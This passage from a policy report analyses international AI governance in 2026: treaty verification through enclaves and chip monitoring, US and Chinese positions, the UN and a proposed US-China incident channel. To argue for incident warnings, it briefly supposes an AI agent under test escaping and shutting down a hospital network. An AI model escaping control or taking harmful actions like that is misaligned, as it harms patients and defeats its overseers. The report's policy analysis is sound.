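| Embedded evaluators | Internal testing and incident reports | Early trials |
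| Published hashes | That the released weights are the tested ones | Common for software, but not part of the agreements on AI access |
| Secure enclaves | Tests on weights that evaluators cannot copy | A recommended control for evaluators |
| Chip tracking and inspection | Undeclared training of large models | A design for a treaty |
| Monitoring built into chips | The kind of work a chip is doing | Still to be developed for this purpose |

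A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its data from other programs, and even from the machine's operator. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to weights. An evaluator's test would run on the model inside the enclave, and only the results would come out. This could ease rival states' fear of theft, but both sides would have to trust the chip's maker, and China might not trust an American company.

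The most detailed plan for verifying a treaty is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The plan is meant to halt progress towards AI that is much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several existing models were trained with more calculations than the upper limit.

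Under the plan proposed by Scher and colleagues, states would locate chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, because the tamper-resistant monitors that could partly replace them do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient today, but concede that it could leak sensitive information and that the political will is missing.

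Governments could adopt the monitoring without the ban. Inspectors who noticed a large undeclared training run could ask for the resulting model to be tested before release. Chip monitoring would not show which customers later used the model or whether an employee had copied its weights, so an access agreement would still need auditors inside the company. The monitoring would also miss a developer who fine-tuned a published model on a few chips, because so few would fall below the limit.

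## Whether the United States and China would join, and what others can do without them

Inspectors can check developers only in countries that let them in, so an agreement on access is much more useful if the countries with the leading developers join it. According to the United Nations panel's preliminary report, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is in the rest of the world. If every state except those two signed an agreement, it would cover at most 10% of that capacity. Adding China would raise the maximum to 25%, and adding the United States instead would raise it to 85%.

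### What the computing shares measure

These figures are rough. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same American and Chinese shares in data that ended in March 2025 and covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They think the distribution is broadly right but warn that countries' shares could change dramatically. They also point out that many customers rent computing power remotely, so a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it.

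The UN panel counted 59 notable AI models produced by American institutions in 2025, 35 by Chinese institutions, and 13 by the rest of the world, or about 12% of the total.

Computing power is a good measure of control over development. A government can inspect a data centre on its own territory and order the company that runs it to test a model before release, but Kenya or France cannot do that to a data centre in Texas.

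But computing power is a poor measure of influence through markets. The panel reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The United States has about 340 million people, so even if all of them were users, roughly two-thirds of the world's users would live elsewhere. Many of those users pay nothing, which reduces their commercial importance. Still, American developers need foreign customers, and those customers' governments decide what companies may sell to them.

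A few other places also control essential parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in theory demand safety conditions from the developers that need the chips, but they have moved closer to the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026, and that Taiwan endorsed its principles separately.

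### What each country has signed

| Text | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Shared concern about frontier risks | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Outside tests before and after release | Agreed | Did not take part |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Outside evaluation and risk thresholds | Signed | Did not sign |
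| UN Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | General cooperation on digital technology | Adopted | Adopted |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| UN resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Shared evidence and discussion | Let it pass without a vote | Let it pass without a vote |
| UN vote on the panel's members, February 2026 | Appointment of 40 experts | Voted against | Did not vote against |
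| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Wider availability and voluntary measures | Signed | Signed |
| Agreement on the cooperation organisation in Shanghai, July 2026 | A new intergovernmental body | Stayed out | Founded it |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Mandatory testing and a possible institution | Not a first signatory | Not a first signatory |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | A common evaluation framework | Attended, but not a first signatory | Not a first signatory |

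The US position changed with the administration in January 2025. Before then, the government supported outside tests of frontier models, at least among its allies. Since then, it has signed only one of the multilateral texts in the table, the New Delhi declaration. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that on the day the New Delhi summit closed, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. The administration evidently did not count a declaration of voluntary measures as global governance, but it voted against the appointments to a scientific panel even though the panel cannot make rules.

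China has signed the broad declarations from three of the four summits and supports a central role for the UN. It has not signed any text mainly about outside testing. This is only weak evidence that it would refuse such tests, because the Bletchley testing group consisted of the United States and friendly governments. China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement is stronger evidence, since India, Indonesia and Kenya signed it.

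The United States and China have both accepted general statements about risk, promises of wider availability, and discussions that leave them free to act, but neither has accepted a duty to let another country's experts examine its companies' models. No text in the table would have forced them to decide who may use a model or when a developer may publish its weights, so their signatures do not show how they would respond to such a text.

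### The Security Council session in September 2026

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI for the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge that can be used for cyberattacks or to cause biological and chemical harm. That argument would make access to models a question of international security, and so a matter for the Council.

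Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center. Five days later, China's foreign ministry said the UN should have a central role in building a fairer system of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The UN Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, so it is the only existing body that could quickly impose a rule on access to advanced AI models. But the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto such a decision. China therefore risks little by supporting the UN on this issue, because it could block any measure aimed at its own developers. The Council is more likely to be useful for discussing military uses of AI, which states have kept out of the scientific panel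 and the Global Dialogue.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

The day after Kratsios spoke, Xi Jinping began a three-day visit to Washington that produced a bilateral agreement on AI. The two governments had spent months preparing it. During the May summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

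In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, so that a serious accident does not escalate into a wider crisis, and on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry calls it an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence. InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

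According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump also set a limit, saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," and claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead. Researchers estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lagged by about three to seven months. Their estimates leave out any stronger models that Chinese companies have not published, so the American lead may be shorter than Trump thinks.

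On 10 November, Bessent described a broader agenda in which he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reported that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

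China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet published its own account.

Neither government has listed access to models or the publication of weights among the subjects of the dialogue. The closest is Bessent's suggestion that the talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The two governments are in dispute over access to chips, but they are handling that outside the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's account of the meeting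 did not mention chips.

### Why each side wants different rules on access

Most leading American developers sell access to models that stay on their own or their partners' servers. This earns them money and gives leverage to the US government, which can order a company to cut off foreign users, as it did in June 2026. A treaty that guaranteed foreign customers continued access would remove that leverage. The administration also wants other countries to follow its example. Bessent said in May that it would build American practices and values into the models and then "roll those out to the world".

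The US administration does not oppose open weights in general, however. Bessent told a congressional committee that he wanted more open models, so that a few large laboratories could not shape regulation to suit themselves (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). He objected to Chinese developers, which he accused of stealing from American models by distillation. The administration is also considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

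Chinese developers have gained users abroad by publishing their models' weights, which foreign customers can keep whatever happens between the US and Chinese governments. Publishing weights also suits companies that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own hardware. A ban on open frontier weights would remove this advantage but barely affect the American companies' main business. China would probably ask for something in return, such as fewer chip restrictions, but the Commerce Department has just tightened them.

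Each side also thinks the other needs the talks more, which gives it little reason to make the first concession. Bessent said China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

### Commitments that could suit both

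| Possible commitment | What it would cost the United States | What it would cost China | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about serious incidents | Some embarrassing disclosures | The same | Agreed in principle |
| Exchange testing methods | Some knowledge about dangerous abilities | The same | On the agenda, according to Bessent |
| Keep specified dangerous abilities from non-state groups | Limits on American open models | Limits on a main route to foreign users | Possible if the list is short |
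| Stop publishing all frontier weights | Little for closed developers | Much of its developers' advantage abroad | Unlikely |
| Guarantee foreign customers continued access | Leverage over allies and rivals | A limit on its own security powers | Unlikely |
| Admit each other's inspectors to laboratories | Possible loss of technical secrets | The same | Very unlikely |

Incident warnings are the easiest thing for the United States and China to agree on because neither has to give up a model. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and shuts down a hospital network in Shenzhen. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A warning that identifies the agent and explains how to block it could prevent retaliation and help the hospitals recover.

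VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports experts' views on what this would require. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

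A warning also cannot arrive before the developer knows what happened, which took OpenAI several days in the Hugging Face case. A government might describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the channel would need technical evidence that the other side could check, such as the addresses the agent used.

The United States and China also share the aim of keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worry about such misuse. But anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so a promise to keep an ability from criminals would have to include not publishing the weights of any model that has it. The two countries could begin with one or two abilities, such as help with making a pandemic virus, and have each government test its own companies'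 models against an agreed threshold. A rule on hacking would be harder to agree, because both states use hacking tools themselves and many customers want models with strong general coding ability.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He expects China to keep competing because it is near enough to believe it can catch up. That is a good reason to doubt a broad treaty, but neither side would have to stop competing to warn the other about incidents.

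### What other states can do without them

Nighat Dad, who served on the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, told Stokel-Walker (*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026) that only a few companies and their home governments can slow AI development. Other states can still influence the terms on which they buy and use AI.

A state can require a company to meet conditions, such as an independent evaluation, before it sells a model there, as Macron has proposed with the Paris principles. The EU already has similar legal powers, and developers that want European customers have to take them into account. Such conditions work best for hosted services, because officials can check who is selling them. They have little effect on downloaded weights or a company's internal use of a model.

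A group of countries could negotiate one contract for their hospitals and utilities to use AI models, and would be more likely to win fair terms on suspension than any one country negotiating alone. They could also vet their own organisations together. If US officials had had a list of vetted foreign hospitals when they began restoring Mythos 5 in June, they could easily have included those hospitals. But no contract would oblige an American company to disobey its own government.

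**Shared testing.** Institutes in any country can test open-weight models and ordinary hosted services without special permission, but they need it to test unreleased models. The UN panel says national and regional safety institutes may help countries build capacity. Local testers could also look for misuse that testers in London or Washington might not think of, such as the panel's example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and local languages.

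Many states are not ready to do any of this. The panel cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Regional groups would let them share testers and lawyers. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests the UN could also let them share incident monitoring, so that each country need not build its own system.

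### Would this change what the two powers do?

One reason to expect other countries to have an effect is that the United States and China both want partners. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, and three weeks later China founded its cooperation organisation with 28 others. Countries that both powers want as partners can ask for better terms. Companies also prefer one set of procedures to many, so if the EU, India and Brazil all required the same test, developers would probably run it for every market. Once American and Chinese companies were already doing the tests, their governments would give up little by endorsing them.

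Sceptics can reply that market pressure is weakest for the models that matter most. If European banks refuse a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, they weaken their own defences, and the developer can still train the model and sell it at home. In June the US government cut off foreigners even though it knew this would hurt American companies' sales. A state that puts security before sales will not change its policy because a foreign customer threatens to leave, particularly when the only comparable suppliers are in the United States or China.

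The sceptics are probably right about governments' emergency decisions and about whether the most dangerous model weights stay private. Their argument is much weaker for testing, documentation and contract terms, where compliance costs a company far less than losing a large market. Other states should therefore concentrate their demands on these areas, and not expect a purchasing group to prevent another sudden shutdown.

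Progress at the UN will depend more on the United States and China. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that convincing the US government to value the UN's role on AI would be "an extremely uphill task". He also noted that any member can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, and that both countries have done so on AI.

### The next decision points

| Date | Event | What could change |
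|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again | Definitions and a starting date for the incident channel |
| 1 January 2027 | A new UN Secretary-General takes office | How hard the UN presses for the risk framework that Guterres requested |
| January 2027 | Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress | US law on export controls and remote access |
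| 10 January 2027 | The US-China trade truce expires | Whether the dialogue survives a new trade dispute |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, in New York | Common understandings on priorities for AI governance |
| 2027 | AI summit in Switzerland | Renewed work on testing and thresholds |
| 2027 | British presidency of the G20 | A text on AI with both powers in the room |
| 2027 | First comprehensive report of the UN panel | Evidence for the Global Dialogue and later negotiations |
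| From September 2027 | UN review of the Global Digital Compact | The future of the panel and the Dialogue |
| November 2027 | Guterres's target date for the risk framework | A common basis for national safety systems |

The Miami meeting depends heavily on the relationship between Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump as saying there would never be a problem while he and Xi were in charge. But Trump's party has lost Congress and he has two years left in office. If the two governments want the incident channel to outlast him, they need to give it staff and written procedures soon.

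The New York session matters most to states other than the United States and China, because the General Assembly has so far authorised the Dialogue to meet only once more. Britain's G20 presidency may be the better chance for a text that both powers accept, since the G20 includes them, India and Brazil but is small enough to negotiate in detail. Britain could start with whatever definition of a serious incident the United States and China have agreed by then, and ask the other members to adopt it.
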